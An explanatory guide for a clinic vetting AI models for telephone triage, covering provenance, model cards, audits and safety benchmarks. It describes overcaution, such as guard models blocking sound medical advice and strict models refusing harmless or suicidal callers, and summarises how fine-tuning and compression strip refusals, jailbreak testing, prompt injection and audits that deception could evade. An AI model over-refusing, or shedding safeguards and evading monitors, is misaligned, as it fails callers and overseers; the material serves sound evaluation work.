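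A model file with a perfect record of its origin may still be dangerous to open, because some formats allow it to contain program code that runs when someone loads the model. Vandendriessche and colleagues load models in isolated containers to limit the damage, and suggest safer formats such as Safetensors, which Hugging Face uses to prevent such code from running. The clinic's IT contractor should choose that format where the supplier offers it and open anything else on a machine that holds no patient data. Comparing hashes gives no protection if the supplier's own file is malicious, because the clinic will have an exact copy of it.

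### Fine-tuning a tested model

A supplier may test a model thoroughly and publish the results, but other people often alter the model and publish it again. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) counted 49,982 models with valid adapter files, which hold a small set of changes to a base model, among 834,963 models on Hugging Face. Recent experiments have measured how much such alterations affect safety, mostly by counting how often a chat model refuses harmful requests.

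In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) took four chat models that refuse most harmful requests and fine-tuned them on harmless material. They then measured the average refusal rate across seven benchmarks. The table shows the change in percentage points for each of the 16 combinations they tried.

| Model | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
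| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tried | not tried |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tried | not tried |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases, although none of the training material was harmful. The same kind of training affected models very differently. Training on code hardly affected Qwen3, but it cut the smaller Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 78% to 14%. The researchers used one training recipe and ran it once per combination, so the individual figures could differ with other settings.

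In one case study close to the clinic's situation, they fine-tuned the smaller Llama on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A clinic that tested only the model's medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

Models that strangers publish may behave differently from those that researchers make for an experiment. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested a selection of the roughly 2,700 derivatives of two small models on Hugging Face. They favoured well-documented derivatives and deliberately included some unsafe ones. The Llama group scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the instruction-trained original. But that average includes the base model from which the original was trained, which scored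 17.5 points lower. Without it, the average loss is about 3 points. One derivative scored 6 points higher than the original, and the Qwen group showed no average loss.

These scores may not be very sensitive. A Llama derivative that someone had deliberately modified to remove its refusals lost only 1.9 points. A deployer choosing a single model also can't take much reassurance from a small average loss, since another derivative in the same group lost 14 points.

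Experiments with other measures also find that fine-tuning weakens safety. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that fine-tuning five families of models for four tasks raised the average success rate of attacks from 32% to 40%. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a model fine-tuned to summarise news became better at summarising, but a guard model judged its rate of unsafe replies in Korean to have risen by 4.5 points. An assessor who tested only in English could miss such a change.

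The size of the loss depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprisingly large differences in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the training setup. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) adds that conclusions can change with the benchmark and the software that judges the answers, and that automatic judgements become unreliable when fine-tuning leaves a model incoherent. The clinic therefore has no standard amount to subtract from a base model's results. It can expect harmless fine-tuning to often weaken refusals, sometimes drastically, and it has to test the version it will use.

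### Merging and compression

Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one without further training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes blending two instruction-trained models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, each with its own base model in varying proportions. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell towards the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat.

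The paper argues that such a blend adds no new risk to the world, because anyone can already download the base model, and that it must be at least as safe as that base. This is little use to a deployer, because their safety evidence was about the instruction-trained model and the blend would give up some of that model's safety. Merging can also restore safety after fine-tuning. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods for doing this and recommends running benchmarks and adversarial tests on the merged model itself.

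Compression is the change the clinic is most likely to make itself. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so a 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter of the space of the usual 16-bit original and may fit on a cheaper server. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested six models and 45 compressed versions of them to see whether a copy that still writes well is also still safe. In ten of the compressed versions, writing quality held up or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points. Seven of the ten were made with two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ.

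Compressing a model can make it refuse harmful requests more often or less often. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. In one kind of test, one copy produced harmful content more often than its original. In another, a copy of Llama 3.2 complied with harmful requests about ten points less often, but it also refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks. On a triage line, a model like that might turn away a worried parent who asks how many tablets are dangerous. Kadadekar had tested AWQ and GPTQ copies of the same Llama model and found that they refused harmful requests over 20 points less often. The two studies used different software and prompts, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but neither the name of a model nor the number of bits is enough to predict how compression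 will affect its refusals.

Kaya also made random changes to the weights as large as the rounding errors from compression. Their effects averaged close to zero, whereas the real rounding errors shifted behaviour in a consistent direction. *Lost in Refusal* describes a similar check for fine-tuning, in which random changes as large as the real ones produced no detectable rise in unsafe replies. An assessor therefore can't judge a derivative by how far its weights have moved. Kaya concludes that each compressed copy needs to be compared with its original.

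These experiments tested only models that write text, and mostly counted refusals. They provide no direct evidence about how compression affects a speech recogniser's accuracy on medicine names or which protocol a retrieval model returns. If the clinic compresses either one, it should run the same recordings or queries through the original and compressed versions and have a nurse look at the differences. It should do the same for the guard model, using both drafts that should be blocked and drafts that should pass.

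### Inferring a model's parent from its behaviour

Suppliers do not always name the base model they built on, and a supplier that has broken the base model's licence has good reason not to. Researchers have therefore tried to identify the base model from the supplied model's behaviour. The method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a varied set of prompts to the supplied model, its supposed base model and several unrelated models. Unrelated models sometimes agree by chance, so the method tests whether the supplied model agrees with the supposed base model significantly more often than with any of the others.

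*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a suspect model descends from a known parent. Right answers are poor evidence of descent because many models share them. The method therefore looks for questions on which the parent gives the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options, and unrelated models seldom give that answer. If the suspect makes the same mistakes, it is probably related to the parent. In one example with 40 such questions, a known derivative matched the parent's answer on 39 and an unrelated model matched it on 10.

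Across 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, Stemma identified 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs. Comparing a model with 100 unrelated candidates would therefore produce about one false match, so the test works better for checking a specific suspicion than for searching all of Hugging Face. Zhang and colleagues also assume the supplier has not adapted the model to evade the test.

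A third approach, in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), uses the order of the parent's training examples. Later examples partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones, and a derivative inherits this pattern. The test needs a record of that order, which the parent's developer has but the clinic almost certainly does not.

Stemma could be of some use for the clinic's language model, because it needs only text answers from the model being tested and the supposed parent's internal scores for each possible answer. The clinic can get those scores if the parent is an open model. Stemma cannot test the retrieval model, which returns lists of numbers instead of text. But the clinic can download both that model and its declared base, and its contractor can compare their weights directly.

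## What suppliers document, and who checks it

Once the clinic has traced its four models, it can read what the suppliers have published about how the models behave and what customers may do with them. Most of this material comes from companies that want the clinic's business, so the clinic also has to find out whether anyone independent has checked it.

### What model cards leave out

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found model cards for 498. A search of the documentation for safety keywords drawn from NIST's risk areas found at least one for 376 models (75.2%). Information security came up for 288 models and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers for 256. Harmful bias, which is a greater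 concern for a triage line than weapons are, came up for only 183.

A keyword is weak evidence, because a card can mention a risk that nobody measured. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often rely on warnings such as "may generate harmful content", without saying how the supplier tested the model or when it failed. Such a warning applies to practically every language model, so it is of little use to the clinic. Using their AIBOM tool, Erfan and colleagues found a safety-risk assessment for fewer than 10% of a much larger set of models. The two studies chose their models differently, but some of the gap between 10% and 75% is probably due to cards that name a risk without assessing it.

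A model's developer is a better guide than its popularity to how much safety documentation it has. Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the amount of safety material, and that Meta and Google used safety keywords more often than Alibaba did for its Qwen models.

A supplier can also publish a card that omits a serious risk. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) describes a manual check of public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 had cards, but neither card reported any evaluation concerning children, explicit content or child sexual abuse material. Only OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety. Several popular generators, including Midjourney, had no public card. The paper adds that missing documentation does not prove that safeguards are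 missing, which the clinic should remember when it reads the cards for its own models.

Gaps in suppliers' safety documentation are partly due to the usual format. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original model card template includes ethical considerations but has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. A better template would help, but it wouldn't ensure that the tests were rigorous. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present complete documentation as if it showed that they were.

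### System cards from the large laboratories

Large laboratories publish system cards, which cover a model and the safeguards around it. Laws in the EU and California now require some safety disclosures, mainly about models trained with the most computing power.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers one model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If the clinic used Fable, it would have to check which configuration each result refers to. It should also test whether the biology safeguards ever interrupt an ordinary call about an infection.

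Sometimes the evidence is spread over several system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supports part of its risk assessment by comparing the model with an earlier one, Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). A deployer that wants to know why Opus 5 is acceptable therefore needs the evidence on Fable 5 too.

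Other suppliers' figures have the same limits for a clinic. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, Sol. The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's tests had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. The hallucination rate is more relevant to the clinic, and such a large improvement is a fair reason to shortlist Astra. But the clinic can't multiply 4.2% by its number of daily calls to predict how many patients will hear invented advice, because its callers, protocols and instructions differ from those in OpenAI's tests.

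### Usage policies and terms of service

A usage policy lists what a supplier forbids customers to do with its model. The clinic needs to know whether any of its suppliers forbids medical advice, but it may not find this in the model card. Chae and colleagues found an explicit licence for 85% of the 500 models but a usage policy for only 21.2%. They did not count the policy that Alibaba publishes for Qwen, because neither the cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so a deployer that reads only the card and licence could easily miss a supplier's rules.

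A usage policy that is separate from the model's licence may not bind anyone. Most Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights and, in Chae and colleagues' reading, allows no extra limits on use. American courts have also been sceptical of terms that a customer could reach only through a link and had no reason to notice. Meta makes its usage policy part of the Llama licence, so that policy is more likely to be enforceable. A clinic that finds a restriction in either a separate policy or a licence would be safer getting written permission than relying on the restriction being unenforceable.

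Terms of service for paid models also set out who is liable when something goes wrong. They may leave out the details the clinic most needs for its daily operations, such as how long the supplier stores transcripts. Deployers often send suppliers a questionnaire to fill these gaps. FactSheets, an existing format for supplier declarations, covers data retention and monitoring. *EvalCards* objects that a FactSheet describes a whole service, which may contain several models, so it is hard to tell evidence about the model from facts about the service. A clinic that buys a service needs both, so it should ask the supplier to state which test results concern the model alone.

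### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic comparison of suppliers' disclosures is an annual index led by researchers at Stanford. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on one flagship model each. It used 100 indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. Of the indicators, 34 cover the data, labour and computing power behind a model, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

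Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, using an AI agent to help search and checking everything it found. Two researchers then scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could respond before the scores became final.

The average score on the Index was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues describe the latest fall as a deterioration. But they also made the test harder, keeping only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and adding 55 completely new ones, so the 17-point drop is a poor measure of how much less companies disclosed.

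The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's project summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its energy use in training, which it had published a year earlier. But IBM and Writer raised their scores on the harder test, so other companies' low scores seem to be due in good part to what they chose to disclose.

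Companies disclosed much more about what their models can do than about what might go wrong. Twelve of the 13 published capability results, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Only IBM provided enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Three companies reported how well their safeguards worked, and none disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose more about capabilities because those results attract customers, while risk results could help someone sue.

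Like ES-Trace, the Index measures only disclosure, so a high score doesn't show that a model is safe. It also covers only one of the clinic's four components, the general language model, and newer models have since overtaken the flagship models it scored in 2025. A deployer can still look up the detailed answers about its supplier in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), which collects the reports on all 13 companies.

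### Two suppliers and the triage risks

Suppose the clinic is choosing between a closed model from Anthropic and an open one from Meta. Wan and colleagues scored Claude 4 and Llama 4 on everything the companies had disclosed, so if they marked an item as missing, the model's card either omitted it or covered it too vaguely to earn the point. The table applies their findings to five risks from the clinic's list. Some of the missing information may appear in newer documents.

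| Triage risk | Anthropic, Claude 4 | Meta, Llama 4 | What the clinic still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | Published risk results at release | Earned no point for risk results at release | Whether the assistant gives advice that is not in the protocols |
| Unequal performance across groups | Did not disclose the mix of languages in its training data | Did not disclose the mix of languages either | Whether callers with limited English get worse advice |
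| Prompt injection | Listed its safeguards and reported how well they worked | Earned no point for listing the safeguards added in training | Whether a caller can override the clinic's instructions |
| Loss of privacy | Earned no point for its disclosures on keeping and deleting data | The clinic can run the model on its own server | Who can read the call records |
| Restrictions on model use | Published permitted and prohibited uses | Published permitted and prohibited uses | Whether telephone triage is among the permitted uses |

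Anthropic's documents give the clinic more evidence about risk testing, while Meta's open weights reduce the need to trust a supplier with what patients say. Neither company's documents can establish whether the assistant fails to ask about a decisive symptom or whether callers trust it too much. Those risks depend on the clinic's protocols and how it words its advice, which neither supplier has seen.

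### Suppliers as judges of their own models

A supplier decides which tests to run, which results to publish and whether the model is ready to sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this conflict of interest can put safety teams under pressure to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date. A supplier's staff may also share blind spots, even when they are all honest.

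Written commitments do little to constrain this discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. The study covers only written policies, so actual practice could be better or worse, and it concerns dangers far larger than a bad triage decision. Clinics can still use it to see how much a supplier's promises leave to the supplier's judgement.

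Independent assessors have less to gain from a favourable result than suppliers do. They can also bring a wider range of expertise, according to *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. The main difficulty is access, because an outsider who can use only the public product may miss what a supplier's own staff would see at once. A supplier that grants more access often influences what the outsider may examine and publish.

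### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors get secure access to confidential information and state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They also give their own rough cost estimates.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost |
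|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The system through an API, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Some model internals, test logs and decision records, plus interviews with staff across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
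| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The computing hardware as well, with unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Completely new ways of evading inspection | Several million dollars a year |

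In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable, and the researchers recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They proposed AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers and expected it to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. The top two levels still needed research.

A customer should check the audit's assurance level before reading its conclusion. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements without verifying them, so "we found no evidence of a problem" may mean only that they found nothing obvious in three weeks. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one it sells. That would help the clinic a lot, since it has no way to check this itself.

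The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A hospital or clinic could also rely on too narrow an assessment if it accepts a certificate without asking what the assessor examined. The organisation adds that assessors still find it hard to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to measure, so even an independent assessor's results may be unsound.

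### Why a good audit may not answer the clinic's question

*Frontier AI Auditing* covers developers of closed models and leaves out companies that only deploy models built by others. Even if the scheme worked perfectly, it would probably cover the clinic's language model but not the three models the clinic downloaded.

The audit might not cover the right version of the language model either. Suppliers run many versions at once, and auditors may concentrate on the flagship while the clinic pays for a smaller, cheaper one. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". They also warn of "configuration drift", in which changing the instructions, filters or document sources makes an audit out of date even though the model's weights have not changed.

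The clinic's own setup can have a similar effect. An auditor might correctly find that a model gives careful medical information. If the clinic then instructs the model to keep every reply under 20 words, because callers lose track of long ones, the model might drop its advice to ring back if the symptoms get worse. The auditor would never have seen that instruction. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want audits of developers to go alongside assessments of particular deployments in high-risk settings.

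The clinic still benefits from an audit of its supplier, because an auditor with internal access can investigate how well the supplier protects customers' data and whether managers overruled the safety team before the launch. The clinic can't learn either by playing recorded calls to the assistant.

### When to ask, test or reject

A clinic that rejected every model with missing information would have few to choose from. Eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index earned no points for disclosing the size, languages or subject matter of their training data, or for giving outsiders access to it. So the clinic has to decide which missing information matters for triage and whether anyone can supply it.

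The clinic should ask when the supplier knows the answer and has no obvious reason to withhold it. For example, six of the 13 companies had not published a protocol for numbering and retiring versions of their models, so the clinic might ask how much notice it will get before the version it tested is retired. Asking can work well. When Wan and colleagues sent companies their draft scores, the companies clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 disclosures each, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. A small clinic has less influence than a published ranking, but it can require a written answer before it signs a contract.

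The clinic should test when the missing fact concerns behaviour it can observe. Suppose the guard model's card doesn't report how often the model blocks harmless medical advice. A nurse can write 300 acceptable drafts and count how many are blocked. If none are, the clinic can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, provided the drafts resemble those the assistant will produce. If 30 are, the clinic can expect roughly one good reply in ten to be blocked and the caller sent to the nurses' queue.

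The clinic should reject a model when the missing fact could hide a serious harm, no test can reveal it, and the supplier refuses to explain. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company denies access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. A supplier may have good reason to keep some details secret, such as how it protects its model from theft, and the clinic might then accept an independent auditor's confirmation instead. But if the language model's supplier won't say whether it keeps callers' transcripts or trains future models on them, the clinic should choose another supplier, even one with worse test results. The clinic cannot find this out by prompting the model, and it cannot retrieve a patient's medical history once the supplier has used it.

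## What benchmark scores say about a component in its intended use

After the clinic has rejected the suppliers that would not answer its questions, it may have three candidate language models left, each with a list of safety scores. To use a score, the clinic has to know what inputs the model received and how its outputs were judged. It then has to decide whether the test was much like a call to the triage line.

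### How a benchmark produces a score

The makers of a safety benchmark write or collect prompts and choose a way to mark the replies. Software can compare a model's answer to a multiple-choice question with the right one. Free text is harder to mark, so some benchmarks look for phrases such as "I can't help with that", and others use a judge model, a second language model that labels each reply safe or unsafe. The makers then combine the labels into one figure, usually the percentage of replies that were safe or unsafe.

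Combining results into one overall score can hide a serious weakness. If a benchmark has ten equally large categories, one of them self-harm, and a model fails a tenth of the self-harm prompts but no others, its overall score is 99%.

A poorly chosen scoring rule can even reward a model that gives the same answer every time. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and decides which are unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which Tirupathi and colleagues also used for LITMUS. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives it an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower. A clinic that chose its guard model by F1 could get one that blocks nearly every draft and sends nearly every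 caller to a nurse.

### AILuminate

AILuminate, one of the best-known industry benchmarks, comes from MLCommons, an association of technology companies and academics, and tests general-purpose chatbots on twelve kinds of hazard. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) group these into physical, non-physical and contextual hazards. The physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass harm. The non-physical hazards are non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The contextual hazards are sexual content and specialised advice (on health, law, finance or elections). These are harmful in some applications and harmless in others, so an assessor can leave them out.

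The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. MLCommons keeps them secret so that developers can't train their models on them, and offers another 12,000 for practice. Several judge models label each reply as violating the rules or not. The tested model's score is the share of its replies that violate the rules, and most of the grades depend on the ratio of this score to a reference system's score. For the reference score, Ghosh and colleagues take the two best-scoring openly available models with fewer than 15 billion weights and use the worse of their two scores.

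| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of replies violate the rules |
| Very good | At most half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times that rate |
| Fair | From one and a half to three times that rate |
| Poor | Three times that rate or more |

If the reference system violates the rules in 2% of its replies and a candidate does so in 1.2%, the ratio is 0.6 and the candidate is graded "good". If better small models later bring the reference down to 0.7%, the unchanged candidate has a ratio of 1.7 and is only "fair", so a grade needs to be reported with the date it was assigned.

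The judges also wrongly mark many safe replies as unsafe, because Ghosh and colleagues tuned them to let few unsafe replies through. The reference system has the same bias, which cancels out some of the error, but the remaining uncertainty can span more than one grade. This evidence alone is not enough reason for the clinic to reject a "good" model in favour of a "very good" one.

Health advice is the category closest to the clinic's work but the least useful to it. A reply passes if it carries a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional, and human annotators are told not to judge accuracy. A model could tell a caller with chest pain to rest, add that they may wish to see a doctor, and pass. It could fail for correctly telling someone to hold a burn under cool water without a disclaimer. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that AILuminate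 does not test. The benchmark also uses single exchanges, whereas a triage call takes several.

A good grade also may not apply when someone is trying hard to misuse the model. MLCommons has a draft benchmark for deliberate attempts to get round safeguards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that nearly every system scored worse on it than in ordinary use, some by a full grade or more. The draft results don't name the models, so the clinic can't use them to choose one.

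### Choosing benchmarks by risk

A deployer should start from its own list of risks and look for benchmarks that test for them, because the scores suppliers advertise may measure something else. Suppose a hospital uses a model to find patients' names in letters so staff can remove them before sharing the letters with researchers. The model returns only names that appear in the letter, so its score on a test of abusive language hardly matters. The hospital needs to know how many names the model misses, and whether it misses Vietnamese names more often than English ones.

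Even benchmarks for the same risk can give very different results. Stanford HAI reports two measures of hallucination. When the company Vectara had models summarise news articles, the 15 best added false information in 1.8% to 5.4% of cases. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had 26 models answer factual questions from memory or decline to answer, and their hallucination rates ranged from 22% to 94%. The clinic's language model works from protocol passages that the retrieval model supplies, so the summarising test is closer to its use. The memory test still gives some indication of what might happen when retrieval returns nothing relevant.

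For the clinic's four models, the search might go like this:

| Component | Risk | Published results worth finding | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | Unequal performance | Word errors by accent and age | Medicine names over the clinic's phone line |
| Retrieval model | Wrong protocol | How often the right passage comes first in medical searches | Garbled or everyday descriptions of symptoms |
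| Language model | False information | Faithfulness to a supplied document | Questions it should have asked but didn't |
| Guard model | Blocking good advice | Errors on both harmful and harmless text | Drafts about overdoses, bleeding or sex |

AILuminate would contribute little to this table, although its self-harm grade is worth a look for the language model.

### Probability and severity

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., January 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and classifies the risks they test. For 170 (81%), the makers had decided in advance which failures to look for and how to trigger them. Another 33 were designed to find new forms of a known risk, and only two were designed to find failures that nobody had anticipated. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative.

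The remaining five covered problems that other fields have documented well but safety benchmarks seldom include. For example, models often do worse when real inputs differ from their training data, and some groups of people suffer more from the errors than others. A phone line whose callers are old, ill or speaking a second language faces both problems. The review also found little on failures that build up over several steps, and 68% of the benchmarks used only single exchanges.

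Safety engineers usually describe a risk by how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Yu and colleagues want benchmark scores to reflect both, but most reflect neither. They found that 79% of the benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

To get closer to likelihood, the researchers multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of requests concerning self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. About 6% of real queries were sexual, while only one in 2,000 concerned self-harm. By the formula, the model would comply with a sexual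 request about once in 110 queries and with a self-harm request about once in 90,000. (The paper's table gives about once in 800 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) However, encouraging one person to hurt themselves is a far more severe harm than writing something obscene.

The clinic can do the same calculation, but it needs frequencies from its own calls. If one caller in 200 mentions self-harm, the same model would go wrong about once in 9,000 calls, ten times the rate estimated from the public conversations. The clinic also has to check whether refusal is the right measure, because a chatbot may pass a safety benchmark by declining to discuss suicide, which would be a failure in a triage assistant talking to a suicidal caller.

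Harm estimates that account for how many people use each model can also mislead someone choosing a model. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate replies equally often (12.5%), yet the estimated burden of harm was about 14 times higher for Sol. This is mainly because they estimated ChatGPT's share of users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. That difference might matter to a health ministry, but the clinic will have the same callers whichever model it picks, so it should compare the models' risk per call.

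### Safety scores and general capability

A model's safety score can rise just because the model has become more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (2024), a large analysis of safety benchmarks, found that model rankings on many of them closely followed general capability. It warned that developers could therefore present gains in capability as progress on safety.

Later results are more mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality, as rated by users, and its avoidance of harmful actions. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means no such relationship.) Wang and colleagues found that the correlation can also depend on how a benchmark is scored. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test when they measured accuracy on safe and unsafe records together, but only 0.16 when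 they counted just the safe records that a model recognised as safe.

Benchmarks with similar names may also measure different things. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers meant to measure. Benchmarks within a safety group often agreed only weakly on how the models ranked. BBQ, a popular test of social bias, asks questions about people from different social groups. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy matched those on reasoning tests better than those on other bias tests, so a high score may mainly show that a model reads carefully. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias result in a commercial model release. The clinic can't take a high BBQ score as evidence that callers with limited English will get equally good advice.

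*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a statistical analysis of 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying "safety" ability explained 47% of the variation, while three abilities explained 77%. One of the three was strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful. The strictest model could therefore be a poor choice for a triage line.

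The same model can rank near the top on one safety benchmark and near the bottom on another. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on three agent benchmarks, the small Llama 3.1 was the safest on AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task a model carries out. But it was the worst at recognising safe records in R-Judge and almost the worst at resisting instructions planted in its inputs. The researchers also report that they first mistakenly saw a trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, because the correlation was −0.64 across seven models, but it was 0.02 across all 18. A clinic comparing three models will often see similar false patterns by chance.

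### SafeAlert

Public benchmarks can miss a failure completely because they contain nothing like the deployer's material. In *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems*, Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026) built SafeAlert, a test for Nigerian financial companies, which use language models to detect fraud and talk to customers. The researchers wrote 150 messages and had six commercial models classify each as safe, suspicious or a scam. Sixty-six of the messages imitated genuine alerts from Nigerian banks and payment apps, 58 were scams and 26 were ambiguous. The researchers also used 160 prompts to test whether the models would produce fraudulent material.

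The researchers ran every test with no standing instructions, then with general instructions to behave safely, and then with instructions that named Nigerian institutions and explained how to tell real messages from fraud. With no instructions, GPT-4o mini flagged 81.8% of the genuine bank messages as suspicious or fraudulent, and Mistral Small flagged 84.8%. General instructions cut these rates to 39.4% and 45.5%. With the Nigerian instructions, both models flagged 48.5%, more than with the general ones.

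Other models had the opposite problem and missed too many scams. With the Nigerian instructions, Llama 3.3 flagged only 6.1% of genuine messages but missed about a quarter of the scams. Grok 3 Mini had the best balance, flagging 9.1% of genuine messages and missing 3.4% of scams.

The share of prompts that yielded usable fraudulent material also depended heavily on the instructions:

| Model | None | General | Nigerian |
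|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 85.0% | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 36.3% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Mistral Small | 99.4% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.0% | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 21.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

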